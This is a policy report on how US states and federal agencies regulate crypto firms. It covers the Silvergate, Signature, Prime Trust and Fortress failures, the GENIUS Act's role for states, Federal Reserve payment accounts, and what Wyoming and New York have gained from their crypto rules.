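Silvergate Bank's dependence on the crypto industry caused the run. Its loss on bonds came from an ordinary banking mistake, which Silicon Valley Bank made on a larger scale with technology companies as its depositors. The Federal Reserve's inspector general, in *Review of the Supervision of Silvergate Bank* (2023), blamed the concentration in crypto deposits, rapid growth and weak management. The inspector general also found that Federal Reserve examiners should have acted earlier and more forcefully as the bank moved away from community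 banking. In 2024 the Federal Reserve and California fined the bank a combined $63 million for failing to properly monitor transactions on its payment network. That failure had more to do with crypto than the bond loss did, since many customers had come to the bank for the network.

Signature was much larger, and crypto customers held only about a fifth of its deposits at the end of 2022. Most of the rest came from businesses such as law firms and property companies. About 90 percent of all its deposits were above the federal insurance limit. On March 10, the day Silicon Valley Bank failed, customers withdrew $18.6 billion within hours. New York closed the bank two days later.

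Barney Frank, a former congressman on Signature Bank's board, said that regulators had closed the bank to send a message against crypto. New York's Department of Financial Services denied this and said that the bank could not give reliable figures for its cash needs. The size of the withdrawals supports the department. *FDIC's Supervision of Signature Bank* (2023) identifies poor management as the root cause of the failure, in particular fast growth funded by uninsured deposits with little planning for a run. It also says that crypto contributed, because management had not understood that trouble elsewhere in the industry could make the bank's depositors nervous. Silvergate had announced its closure two days before the run.

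The FDIC admitted that it had struggled for years to staff the team that examined Signature, had delivered findings late and could have escalated its criticisms sooner. The bank's overall rating stayed satisfactory until the weekend it closed. New York's regulator also acknowledged, in its own review, that it had too few staff and was slow to escalate problems. The two banks had federal examiners as well as state ones, and both groups acted too late.

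Federal membership made more difference after the failure. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC used an emergency exception to protect all of Signature's depositors, including those above the insurance limit. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $2.5 billion and recovered such costs through a charge on banks. Prime's and Fortress's customers had no comparable fund. Even when a trust company keeps customers' cash at an insured bank, the insurance pays only if that bank fails. It does not replace money that the trust company itself has lost or spent.

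| Firm | Main supervisors | Size of the problem | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Trust | Nevada | $85.6 million owed in cash, $2.9 million held | Share what the bankruptcy recovers |
| Fortress Trust | Nevada | $12.3 million owed in cash and crypto, $1.3 million held | Depend on a receiver and state bonds |
| Silvergate | California and the Federal Reserve | About two-thirds of crypto deposits left in one quarter | Repaid by the bank |
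| Signature | New York and the FDIC | About a fifth of deposits left in one day | Protected by the federal government |

### Are state examiners more lenient?

Four failures can't show whether state supervision is weaker in general, because they include no comparison of the same firm under different examiners. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) makes that comparison for ordinary banks. State and federal agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks. The law sets the rotation in advance, so neither the bank nor a worried supervisor chooses the examiner.

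Both kinds of examiner rate banks on the same scale, from 1 for the soundest to 5 for the weakest, based on matters such as capital, loan quality and cash. The researchers compared each bank's ratings across different examinations. A bank's risk does not depend on who examines it, so a regular difference between the two kinds of examination must come from the examiners.

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades by upgrading banks more often. After federal visits, banks reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits, so the ratings affected how banks behaved. States with a wider gap between the two sets of ratings had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the government aid received in the financial crisis.

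The researchers attributed the gap mainly to state examiners giving more weight to local economic conditions and, to some extent, having fewer resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there. Fortress had hired Wyoming's former interim banking commissioner as its head of licensing, according to Crowdfund Insider. The hire looks bad, but the best evidence from ordinary banking does not suggest that such moves explain lenient supervision.

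Defenders of state supervision argue that a tougher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. A state examiner may know that a local employer is about to reopen and that its workers will repay their loans. A federal examiner who marks those loans down can push a sound bank to stop lending just when its town needs credit. The link between lenient ratings and later failures is some evidence against this argument, but it rests on comparing states, and the states hit hardest by the housing crash differed from the rest in many other ways.

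Firms under federal supervision have failed too. Washington Mutual and IndyMac, the two best-known savings institutions to fail in 2008, had as their main supervisor a federal agency that Congress later abolished. There is also some evidence that a choice of supervisor can help. In *Is Three a Crowd?*, Rosen (2003) found that banks that switched their main federal regulator tended to earn higher returns afterwards, without a matching rise in failures. If scarce resources explain part of the leniency, a state could fix that by paying for more examiners.

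The main finding, that state examiners gave the same banks better ratings than federal examiners did, still holds after these replies. But the replies weaken the inference that federal examiners would have prevented a failure, and the cases of Silvergate and Signature weaken it further.

The study also applies to crypto only in part. It covers insured banks that make loans, where a lenient state examiner knows that a federal one will check the same books next time. Prime and Fortress had no federal examiner to follow the state one, so leniency or lack of time could do more harm. But the study measured judgments about loans and capital, while Prime failed because it lost access to a wallet, which an examiner who is strict about loans could easily miss. The weight state regulators give to local conditions might matter in Nevada, where the regulator's mission includes promoting economic development,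 though there is no sign in the filings that this affected how it treated either firm.

### The states where the customers lived

Some of the earliest action against crypto firms came from states that had not tried to attract them. BlockFi and Celsius took customers' coins, lent them out and paid the customers interest. The firms were not banks, but state securities regulators can act against anyone who sells an unregistered security to their residents, wherever the seller is based.

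New Jersey ordered BlockFi to stop offering new interest accounts in July 2021, and Alabama, Texas, Vermont and Kentucky soon brought actions too. BlockFi had raised about $14.7 billion through these accounts. In February 2022 it agreed to pay $100 million, half to the SEC and half to the states, and stopped opening such accounts for Americans. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. New Jersey, Texas and Alabama took action against Celsius in September 2021, nine months before it froze withdrawals. Celsius filed for bankruptcy in July 2022, owing about $1.2 billion more than it held in assets.

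The regulators deserve credit for this, but they had not discovered the missing money. In their first orders, they said the accounts were unregistered securities, which a company can offer while holding every coin it owes. Registration would have forced the lenders to publish audited financial statements, which might have exposed the problem. The orders limited new business but left existing customers' coins where they were, so many of those customers still had coins there when the lenders failed.

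State regulators had even less power over FTX, whose main exchange was incorporated in Antigua, run from the Bahamas and officially closed to Americans. Its smaller US affiliate had state money transmission licenses. In October 2022, Texas's securities regulator disclosed that it was investigating FTX's interest-paying accounts, a few weeks before the group collapsed owing customers billions of dollars.

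State regulators are responsible for protecting their own residents, but they usually can't inspect a firm that another state supervises. Nevada's regulator could inspect Prime Trust, but it was doing so for customers across the country with the staff and budget of a single state agency.

### Wyoming's record so far

None of Wyoming's three open SPDIs has failed, and none is known to have lost customers' money. But they have been open for a combined total of less than eight years. Even if one SPDI in ten failed each year, there would be a better than 40 percent chance of seeing no failure in that time. Prime Trust alone operated for about seven years before it collapsed.

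Wyoming's rules would have prohibited some of what Prime did. The full-reserve rule bars an SPDI from using depositors' dollars to buy ether, and the state's custody law requires it to keep customers' coins separate from its own. These rules might also help customers in court, though a judge could still find that a bank had mixed the coins beyond tracing. But the rules work only if an examiner notices a breach, and the banks themselves prepare Wyoming's public call reports, as Fortress prepared its monthly reports.

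## How did the federal government respond?

Until 2025, federal agencies mostly refused to recognize the legal arrangements states had created for crypto firms. They dropped most of their objections within a year after the administration changed in January 2025, and Congress gave state supervisors a permanent but limited role in regulating stablecoins. Around the same time, federal regulators began offering crypto firms federal charters, so they now competed strongly with the states.

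### Wyoming reads a federal rule

Investment advisers who control clients' assets generally have to keep them with a "qualified custodian", a federal category that includes banks and some trust companies. In October 2020 Wyoming's Division of Banking told Two Ocean Trust, a trust company it supervised, that the firm could hold digital assets for customers and met the federal definition of a qualified custodian. Advisers manage trillions of dollars, so the division's view would have been very valuable to Wyoming's trust companies if the SEC had agreed.

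SEC staff responded on November 9, 2020, that the letter expressed only Wyoming's view, and they asked the public to comment on which state trust companies should qualify. They did not say that Two Ocean failed the test. But an adviser who relied on Wyoming's letter took a legal risk that Wyoming couldn't remove, and few advisers had a reason to take it.

SEC staff gave a clearer answer almost five years later. In a letter on September 30, 2025, they wrote that they would not recommend enforcement against advisers and investment funds that treat state trust companies as banks when placing crypto with them. The adviser must check every year that the state has authorized the company to hold crypto, and must review its audited financial statements and a report on its internal controls. The custody agreement must keep the assets separate and bar the company from lending them without consent.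 Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw objected that the letter weakened a basic protection for investors.

One week later, Fortress Trust told Nevada's regulator that it was insolvent or close to it. An adviser who insisted on those documents would probably have avoided Fortress, which had stopped sending financial statements even to its regulator. The conditions offer some protection, but they leave a private customer to do checks that a federal examiner would do at a national bank.

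On January 23, 2025, three days after the new administration took office, SEC staff also withdrew accounting guidance that had discouraged banks from holding crypto. In March 2022 the staff had told companies to record the coins they kept for customers as a liability on their own balance sheets, which could force a bank to hold capital against coins it didn't own. Congress then made the change hard to undo by passing the GENIUS Act (*119th Congress Public Law 27*), which forbids the SEC and the federal bank regulators from imposing such a requirement on banks or trust companies.

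### The Federal Reserve's limit on member banks

The Federal Reserve Board went further than the SEC staff. On January 27, 2023, the day it announced that it had rejected Custodia's application for membership, it published a policy statement on state-chartered banks that are members of the Federal Reserve System. The Board would presume that these banks, insured or not, could do only what national banks may do, unless a federal law or rule allowed more. A bank could ask for an exception if it had a clear and compelling reason and a sound plan for managing the risks. The Board added that issuing tokens on open, public blockchains, as Custodia had planned to do, was very probably unsafe for a bank.

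Under the statement, a bank like Custodia would remain in Tier 3 if it stayed outside the System. If it managed to join, it would move to Tier 2 but lose any power that Wyoming had given it beyond those of a national bank. The Board reasoned that banks taking the same risks should face the same limits, because otherwise they would seek out the weakest supervisor. But a firm has little reason to choose a state charter that allows only what the federal one allows, so the statement was the clearest federal attempt to block the state regimes.

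The Board withdrew the statement on December 17, 2025. Its replacement lets member banks without deposit insurance ask to do things that national banks may not. Insured state banks still need the FDIC's permission for those activities under a 1991 law. Governor Michael Barr voted against the change because he thought it would encourage banks to look for lenient rules. The change may make little practical difference, because the OCC had told national banks in March 2025 that they no longer needed its advance approval for crypto custody and some stablecoin business, which also loosened the old limit for state member banks.

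### A federal charter as an alternative

A national trust bank holds assets for others across the country but generally does not take deposits or make commercial loans. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency conditionally approved such charters for five firms offering crypto services, according to the Congressional Research Service. Circle and Ripple applied to open new banks. BitGo, a South Dakota trust company, applied to convert, as did Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos, which were New York trust companies. Anchorage Digital had converted from a South Dakota trust company in 2021. Once a firm converts, the state no longer supervises it or collects supervision fees from it.

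A federal charter can let a custodian operate without getting permission from each state. It also puts the firm in Tier 2 when it applies for a Federal Reserve account, but Reserve Banks approved no Tier 2 applicant between December 2022 and May 2026.

The main threat to Wyoming is competition for custody, which was meant to be the SPDIs' main business, because national trust banks can hold digital assets under a federal supervisor. Kraken's parent applied for a national trust charter for this reason, but it kept the Wyoming bank, which can take dollar deposits and has the limited Federal Reserve account. The power to take deposits without federal insurance is now the SPDI charter's most distinctive feature. Neither kind of bank can lend yet.

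A state charter also helps protect a company if federal regulators change their minds. The OCC had conditionally approved Paxos once before, in April 2021, but the approval lapsed in 2023 before Paxos could open a national bank. Paxos kept operating under its New York charter throughout. Federal supervision can also be demanding. In 2022 the OCC ordered Anchorage to fix its anti-money-laundering controls, and it did not lift the order until 2025.

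State regulators dislike the competition. According to *States aim to keep stablecoin purview* (Dautner, 2026), the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) complained to the Treasury in June about the OCC's plan to let national trust banks do business that neither the GENIUS Act nor the National Bank Act authorizes. The supervisors have their own charters to protect, but their complaint is much the same as the one the Federal Reserve had made about the states, that a regulator was widening its charter in ways that could attract firms.

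### What the GENIUS Act leaves to the states

Under the GENIUS Act, only approved issuers may issue payment stablecoins in the United States from January 18, 2027, and a state can grant the approval. *OCC Finalizes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act on Payment Stablecoins* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the act with the National Currency Act of 1863. Congress tried to push state banks into federal charters in the 1860s, but the GENIUS Act kept a role for states in regulating issuers up to a size limit.

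| Who issues the coin | Supervisor up to $10 billion | Supervisor above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a federally insured bank | The bank's federal regulator, alongside the state for a state bank | The same |
| Nonbank or uninsured national bank with OCC approval | OCC | OCC |
| State-chartered bank with state approval | The state | The state and the bank's federal regulator, unless it gets a waiver |
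| Other firm with state approval | The state | The state and the OCC, unless it gets a waiver |

A state-supervised issuer that grows past $10 billion has 360 days to move to shared supervision, or it must stop issuing new coins until it is back under that limit. When the act passed, only Tether's and Circle's dollar coins were well above $10 billion. Tether is based abroad and Circle wanted a federal charter, so the limit would have affected few of the issuers that states supervised.

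The basic rules are the same whoever supervises the issuer. Every issuer must hold at least a dollar of cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets for every dollar of coins, and it may not pay interest to holders. An accounting firm examines the issuer's reserve report every month. The issuer's chief executive and chief financial officer certify the report and face criminal penalties if they knowingly certify a false one. If the issuer fails, coin holders have first claim on the reserves.

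The full reserve resembles Wyoming's rule for SPDIs, and New York had required something similar of its stablecoin issuers since 2022. The monthly outside examination is stricter than Nevada's approach to Fortress, where the regulator lifted its restrictions based on the company's own reports. Holders' priority for repayment is also clearer than it was for Prime Trust's customers, who had to argue in court over whether they still owned their assets.

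State regulators supervise, examine and discipline the issuers they approve, and they can hand some of this work to the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve or the OCC may also take enforcement action against state issuers in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The act requires them to give the state at least 48 hours' written notice, after which they can restrict the issuer's business and limit redemptions. No federal regulator had comparable power over the Nevada trust companies.

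### The test for state rules

An issuer can use the state route only if the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. The Treasury writes the principles for this test, and each state's regulator certifies that its rules meet them. A committee of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC then has 30 days to decide. It approves a state only if all three members find that the state's rules meet or exceed the federal standards.

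If the committee refuses a state's application, the state gets at least 180 days to change its rules and apply again. If the committee refuses a second time, the state can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. Once approved, a state must recertify every year, but the committee can reject the recertification only if a significant change means that the state's rules will no longer keep its issuers sound.

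No state has gone through this process yet, because the act is not in force. States have until January 2028 to submit their first certifications. The Treasury Department's *GENIUS Act Broad-Based Principles* (2026) proposed the standards in April, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

Under the proposal, the Treasury would compare a state's rules with the OCC's regulations and formal interpretations as well as with the act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Treasury issues NPRM on state oversight of stablecoin issuers* (2026). The OCC competes with the states for issuers, so it could change the standard that its competitors have to meet.

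The CSBS asked the Treasury to let states treat the federal standards as a safe harbor where the act's minimum is unclear. A state that copied those standards would pass, and one that took another approach might still pass. CSBS members also want to be able to set stricter requirements and to apply after the first year. One argument for the Treasury's approach is that a stablecoin circulates everywhere, so the customers of a weakly supervised issuer would mostly live in other states. But if states have to follow every OCC interpretation, they will be administering the OCC's rules with little room to experiment.

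Congress rewarded states that had acted early. A state with rules for digital assets or stablecoins in place by mid-January 2026 gets a faster review. States whose rules were in place by about mid-April 2025 get a larger reward. Once such a state is certified and has approved at least one issuer, its issuers are presumed fit to stay under state supervision alone, even above $10 billion. A federal regulator can overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence.

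New York probably fits this description best. It had supervised stablecoin issuers for years, and in June it proposed aligning its rules with the federal ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Moves to Align Stablecoin Rules With GENIUS Act* (2026). A state known for strict licensing may therefore gain more from the act than states that tried to attract crypto firms. Wyoming and Nebraska may qualify too, because the act accepts rules for digital assets in general. No firm was chartered under Nebraska's 2021 law until November 2025, but the law's age alone could now make it valuable, much as South Dakota's trust law became valuable when Congress changed the tax code.

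The act also gives firms reasons to choose the federal route. A federal regulator has 120 days to decide on a complete application, and if it misses the deadline, the application counts as approved. It can refuse an application only if the business would be unsafe or unsound, must explain any refusal, and cannot object to a coin because it runs on an open, public blockchain. The Federal Reserve had taken 27 months to refuse Custodia, and in its policy statement it had counted the use of such a blockchain against the company.

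Federal regulators may also exempt an applicant for up to a year if its application is pending when the act takes effect. The provision covers applicants to federal regulators and does not mention firms waiting for their state's certification. But federal applicants' advantage depends on the agencies being ready. The OCC finished most of its rules on October 21, 2026, but had yet to announce when it would accept applications. The Federal Reserve had only asked for comments on its own rules in September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*).

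### Doing business in other states

The GENIUS Act gave state-approved issuers some of the recognition that BankWyse's chief executive had wanted from Congress. An issuer from a certified state will be able to operate in other states without getting their licenses to issue stablecoins. Other states' consumer protection laws will apply to it only as far as they apply to a federally approved issuer, and its home state's law will govern the rest.

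This is close to what *Marquette* did for national banks' credit cards, except that Congress set a federal minimum first, so a state can't attract issuers simply by dropping its reserve requirement. The recognition covers only stablecoin business. A firm that also exchanges bitcoin for customers would apparently still need other states' licenses for that.

A separate provision comes closer to doing for state banks what *Marquette* did for national banks. A state-chartered bank with a subsidiary approved to issue stablecoins may transmit money or provide custody through that subsidiary in any state. The home state must require adequate capital and liquidity and reassess them regularly, but Congress let the home state decide what is adequate. Other states can still check compliance with their own consumer protection laws.

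Banking trade groups asked Congress in August 2025 to repeal this provision because a bank without deposit insurance could use it to do business nationwide without other states' permission. The groups objected partly because their members would face new competition, but the risk they describe is real. The act requires full reserves for the subsidiary's stablecoins, which protects the holders of those coins but not people who use the bank for other payments or for custody. Wyoming cut the funds that a new SPDI needs to open in 2026. If an SPDI used this provision and failed, many of the people who lost money would live in states that had no say in Wyoming's decision.

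### The proposed payment account

Congress did not address the question in Custodia's lawsuit. The GENIUS Act left eligibility for Reserve Bank services unchanged, so a state-approved stablecoin issuer may still lack a Federal Reserve account. With Custodia's case over, state-chartered crypto firms can instead hope for the payment account that the Federal Reserve Board proposed on May 20, 2026.

The account would work much like the one Kraken received in March, with no interest, no discount window or overdraft credit, and no access to the automated clearinghouse. The limit on its closing balance would depend on the bank's expected payments. The Congressional Research Service adds that the account would also exclude the Federal Reserve's cash and check services, and that Reserve Banks would typically decide a request within 90 days.

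The lack of interest matters a great deal to a full-reserve bank, which earns part of its income from its reserves. If Treasuries yield 4 percent, a bank that keeps $10 million in the account every night gives up $400,000 a year. The Federal Reserve wants this effect because it would keep balances small and discourage firms from storing money in the account.

The Board had received 72 comments on an earlier version of the idea. Many supported paying no interest, and some feared that interest would draw deposits out of commercial banks and make loans more expensive. Others asked why holders of payment accounts should be treated worse than holders of master accounts, and two warned that firms would keep too little in the account. The Board considered paying interest up to the balance limit but decided this didn't fit an account meant only for payments.

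While it worked on the proposal, the Board encouraged Reserve Banks to pause decisions on Tier 3 requests so that it could get public comment first and ensure consistent treatment afterwards. The plan was meant to speed up decisions, but the pause delayed them for Wyoming's crypto banks, which are in Tier 3. Kraken already had its account, which gave it a further advantage over Custodia and N3XT.

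Barr dissented again. He argued that the proposal did too little to stop account holders from enabling money laundering and terrorist financing. State-chartered firms would already have to meet federal anti-money-laundering rules. The proposal would add no new requirements, although the Federal Reserve could ask account holders for information about their compliance. Barr's concern is more serious for a bank whose only regular examiner is a small state agency.

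More than two dozen community banks also wrote that the account could put them at a competitive disadvantage, according to *Community banks push back on Fed's 'skinny' account proposal* (Volkova, 2026). Law360's *Fed's 'Skinny' Accounts Need Failure Safeguards, Critics Say* describes the worry that the plan lacks a good way to deal with account holders that get into trouble. Prime Trust and Fortress show why that matters, since denying credit to such a firm protects the Reserve Bank but doesn't return customers' money.

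Comments closed on July 27, 2026. The Federal Reserve's 120-day deadline to reach conclusions on payment access then passed without any public result, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Deadline Passes as Payment Access Debate Continues* (September 17, 2026). No final rule appears to have followed by early December.

### The market-structure bill

Congress has not passed a law for the rest of the crypto market. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act would divide authority over tokens and exchanges between the SEC and the commodities regulator. The House passed it in July 2025. The House version would also have limited states' power to require registration of many tokens, a power Wyoming used against American CryptoFed.

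The bill needed 60 votes to advance in the Senate, but on September 15, 2026, it got 49, with 50 against. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted no, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026) notes that the vote was only on whether to take up the bill. In mid-November Senator Lummis was still accusing Senate Democrats of opposing efforts to close what she saw as contract loopholes for crypto issuers. For now the states keep their securities powers, and the SEC's friendlier approach to crypto rests largely on staff guidance and decisions in individual cases.

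### Did the states persuade Washington?

Supporters of state experiments can claim that Congress learned from them. Senator Lummis of Wyoming and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced a stablecoin bill in April 2024, before the change of administration. Their bill already required full reserves and set a $10 billion limit for state-chartered issuers. Both senators cosponsored the GENIUS Act, which passed the Senate 68 to 30 with Democratic votes. The act's favorable terms for states with existing rules also suggest that legislators had those states in mind.

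The agencies' reversals are much harder to credit to the states. Nothing new had just happened in Wyoming, which had two open SPDIs, when the SEC staff withdrew the accounting guidance in January 2025. Prime Trust, a state trust company, had meanwhile collapsed. The states' record gave the SEC staff more reason to worry about state custodians in 2025 than in 2020, yet the staff became more willing to accept them. The simplest explanation is that new officials had different views about crypto.

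Politics doesn't explain everything the agencies did, though. The SEC staff's cautious reply to Wyoming came during the first Trump administration, only two months before the OCC approved Anchorage's federal charter. The SEC had reason under any administration to resist a state that interpreted a federal rule on its behalf. The Federal Reserve turned Custodia down in January 2023, only weeks after FTX collapsed.

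The states therefore probably influenced the contents of the stablecoin law, while the election determined when federal agencies would change their policies. This affects how long the states' gains will last. A new SEC or Federal Reserve Board could withdraw the custody letter or restore the limit on member banks without Congress. Only Congress could repeal the state route for stablecoins, although the Treasury can still narrow it when it defines "substantially similar."

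## What did the crypto-friendly states gain?

Wyoming has earned very little from its crypto laws, but they have also cost it little. Its published budget figures don't separate crypto firms' jobs, fees and taxes from those of other businesses, so outsiders can only estimate most of the gains.

### Jobs, fees and taxes

Citibank brought 3,000 jobs to South Dakota, but Wyoming has no comparable figure. Apart from the chief executive, an SPDI's staff can work anywhere. Even if each of the three open SPDIs employed 50 people in Wyoming, which is probably an overestimate, the total would be 150.

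Wyoming's biggest gain is Kraken, the exchange that owns one of those banks. Kraken moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Cheyenne in 2025 and cited Wyoming's laws as a reason, Voreacos (2026) reports in *The real cowboys of crypto*. But most of its staff have long worked remotely, so the move doesn't necessarily mean many employees relocated.

Wyoming has no personal or corporate income tax, so Kraken's profits and salaries bring the state nothing directly, which leaves fees. Wyoming used to charge SPDIs 0.02 percent of the digital assets they held in custody, so a bank with $1 billion of customers' coins would have owed $200,000. In September 2024, Kraken's chief financial officer told legislators that the fee structure was uncompetitive and holding the industry back, according to minutes from the Wyoming Legislative Service Office. The legislature repealed the custody fee from July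 1, 2025, according to PolicyRisk, which summarizes state bills. *Wyoming Senate Bill SF0095 Introduced / Fiscal Note* (Scott, 2025), an official estimate of the bill's cost, had predicted no significant effect on state finances. If the bill already included the repeal at that stage, the fee had been raising little.

The secretary of state's office, which registers companies, takes in far more. It expected about $78.5 million in the current fiscal year, according to Citizen Portal's *Wyoming Secretary of State asks legislature for $125,000*, an automated summary of a budget hearing. Hardly any of that comes from crypto. At Wyoming's minimum annual LLC fee of $60, the 472 DAO LLCs active in May 2025 would pay about $28,000 a year in total.

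Supervision costs taxpayers little, because fees cover the Division of Banking's whole budget. According to another Citizen Portal summary, the division's parent department asked for three more bank examiners. The department's director, Justin Chavis, said the number of regulated firms had grown by about half since 2020 and the number of trust companies had more than doubled. SPDIs can't account for much of that growth, since only five firms have held the charter. Wyoming's crypto reputation may have helped its trust companies, some of which hold digital assets, but the growth figures don't show how much.

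### Laws that almost nobody used

Wyoming's Digital Asset Registration Act took effect in December 2023. It lets owners register digital assets with the secretary of state, which gives them legal recognition and access to the state's courts. By May 2025, the secretary of state had 20 active registrations, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office. Five or six came in at the start, and about one a month after that. At the same pace, the register would hold almost 40 by the end of 2026.

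Two other measures had no users by May 2025. One was the financial technology sandbox that Wyoming created in 2019, which waives some rules for a limited time so that a firm can test a product. Jeremiah Bishop, the banking commissioner, told legislators that his division received several inquiries a year but that no applicant had successfully used the sandbox, mainly because firms had to be based in Wyoming.

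A sandbox is most useful to a small firm that isn't sure its product will work. Such a firm has little reason to move to Wyoming for a temporary waiver of the rules in a state of 589,000 people. Matthew Kaufman, who advised the legislature's blockchain committee, proposed making it easier for Wyoming and other states to recognize each other's sandboxes. He also suggested that many companies stayed out because they found Wyoming's ordinary laws flexible enough. That may be true of some firms, but it doesn't explain why others asked about the sandbox every year and then didn't enter it.

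More applicants might not have meant more innovation. Jeff Rude, the state's insurance commissioner, told the committee that firms in other states' insurance sandboxes had typically wanted exemptions from standard rules and had not brought new ideas.

The other unused measure was a set of rules for open banking, which lets customers share their account data with other companies, such as budgeting apps. No bank had used them two years after the legislature authorized them. Bishop noted that a federal rule on open banking was facing a court challenge. A bank that built a system to Wyoming's rules might therefore have had to rebuild it to meet the federal one.

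### The state's own stablecoin

Wyoming also tried to earn money from crypto directly. In January 2026 it became the first state to sell its own stablecoin, the Frontier Stable Token (FRNT).

Wyoming Governor Mark Gordon vetoed a stablecoin bill in 2022 and let a revised one become law without his signature in March 2023. The law created a commission of state officials and appointed experts. Its director, Anthony Apollo, asked for $5.8 million in January 2024 and hoped to launch the token by the end of that year, according to Frank (2024), *Wyoming Stable Token Seeks $5.8 Million Budget*. The target moved to July 2025, and public sales began on January 7, 2026, during a slump in crypto prices. Some of the delay came from work that a state agency has to do in public. The commission scored 28 blockchains on 25 criteria, ran seven procurements at once and opened its rules to 45 days of comment.

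The commission has too few staff to check the identity of individual customers, so people buy FRNT through resellers such as Kraken. For each token it issues, the commission receives a dollar and holds it in cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets. An accounting firm compares the reserves with the tokens every month. The commission's main selling point is that it will freeze tokens only after a court order and that people may use FRNT for any lawful purpose, whereas private issuers can ban whole categories of purchases.

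Wyoming keeps the interest on its stable token's reserves. Under the original law, the commission had to build a cushion worth 2 percent of all tokens before it could spend any of that interest. If people bought $10 million of new tokens in a month, the cushion had to grow by $200,000. At an interest rate of 3.4 percent, the new reserves would earn only about $28,000 a month and take about seven months to fill their share. In *Wyoming Stable Token Commission Update*, Apollo (2025) warned legislators that if the token kept growing quickly, the commission might never be able to spend any of the interest. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 45, Senate* (2026), interest now pays the commission's running costs first, then fills the cushion and a savings account, and finally goes to public schools.

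So far FRNT has grown too slowly for the cushion to matter. The table compares the 967,948 tokens reported in The Defiant's *Wyoming Puts Its Stablecoin Reserves Onchain With Under $1 Million Outstanding* with three scenarios for July 2026 to June 2028 from the Wyoming Stable Token Commission's *Commission Factbook* (2025).

| | Worst case | Base case | Best case | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
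| Tokens in circulation | 353 million | 509 million | 614 million | Under 1 million |
| Interest over two years | $13.3 million | $19.1 million | $23.0 million | About $66,000 if circulation stays the same |
| Costs over two years | $8.1 million | $8.1 million | $8.1 million | $4 million appropriated |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the projected circulation is probably for the end of the two years. But the base case needs an average of about $280 million in circulation to earn that much interest. FRNT was not growing quickly toward that average, since Voreacos had already put the total at about $1 million in June.

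The Wyoming Legislature's *HB0001H2087*, a proposed amendment to the state budget, would have added $8.1 million for the commission. The Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 27, Senate* (2026) gave the commission $4 million for the two years, and legislators stated that the money should not become part of its standard budget. The commission would need about $59 million of FRNT in circulation, 60 times the September figure, to cover $2 million a year from interest at 3.4 percent.

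The Wyoming Stable Token Commission received about $6 million in its first two budgets and must repay what it spends to the state's general fund. According to a commission brief written after the launch, it has spent under $2.2 million. At the current interest income of about $33,000 a year, repaying even that amount would take more than 60 years. Gordon said at the launch that FRNT "provides another source of funding for our schools", but the interest doesn't yet cover the commission's running costs, which are paid first.

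FRNT's main problem is that few people need it. Shoppers can already pay in dollars, and crypto traders usually want a coin that other traders hold, such as Circle's USDC, which has about $75 billion in circulation. Scott Meier, president of the Wyoming Bankers Association, told Voreacos he would be surprised if more than 1 percent of residents did much with stablecoins. Meier represents FRNT's competitors, but Rob Jennings, co-founder of a cattle-tracking company called CattleProof that took part in the state's pilot, has doubts too. He called FRNT "a great token" but wasn't sure it was commercially viable yet.

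The Wyoming Stable Token Commission is still looking for users. In July 2026 it ran a booth at the Cheyenne Frontier Days rodeo to sign people up for a card that works wherever merchants accept Visa, according to its bulletin (2026).

### New York's strict license

New York took a stricter approach in 2015. Its BitLicense carried a $5,000 application fee, and the exchange Bitstamp estimated the full cost of applying at about $100,000. Kraken, Bitfinex and ShapeShift were among the firms that stopped serving New Yorkers rather than apply. A decade later, the state's Department of Financial Services had approved only a few dozen firms, counting both BitLicenses and trust charters.

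But those firms included some of the largest in the industry. Coinbase, Circle and the crypto arm of Robinhood took BitLicenses, while Gemini and Paxos built their businesses under New York trust charters. Circle later moved its headquarters from Boston to Manhattan. In 2023, New York also began charging licensed firms for the cost of supervising them, two years before Wyoming dropped its custody fee.

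The department has enforced its rules with large fines. It fined Robinhood's crypto arm $30 million in 2022, Coinbase $50 million in 2023 and Gemini $37 million in 2024. In 2025 it fined Block, the owner of Cash App, $40 million and Paxos $26.5 million. The five fines total more than $180 million, far more than Wyoming has earned from crypto. But fines are a poor measure of success, because each one followed a failure that the license did not prevent.

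The license's record on protecting customers is mixed. FTX's American exchange never got one, so New Yorkers could not open accounts there before it collapsed. But the department was supervising Gemini when the company's lending program, Gemini Earn, froze withdrawals in November 2022. The department did not supervise Genesis Global Capital, the partner that borrowed the customers' coins, and it later faulted Gemini for failing to vet that company. Customers got nearly all of their coins back only in 2024.

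The business New York lost because of the license is much harder to measure. Kraken announced its departure, but a start-up that chose another state without saying so would not appear in New York's records. Comparing New York with Wyoming doesn't answer the question either, because the two states differ in far more than their crypto rules. New York has about 20 million residents and many of the banks and investors that crypto firms want to reach, so it can set demanding conditions for entry, while Wyoming has to give firms another reason to come.

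### Did being first last?

Nebraska's 2021 charter law also let existing state banks open digital asset departments. But Telcoin, which planned to issue a dollar stablecoin called eUSD, became the first charter holder more than four years later. Nebraska therefore took little business from Wyoming. Wyoming faces more serious competition from federal trust charters, for which five crypto firms won conditional approval in a single month.

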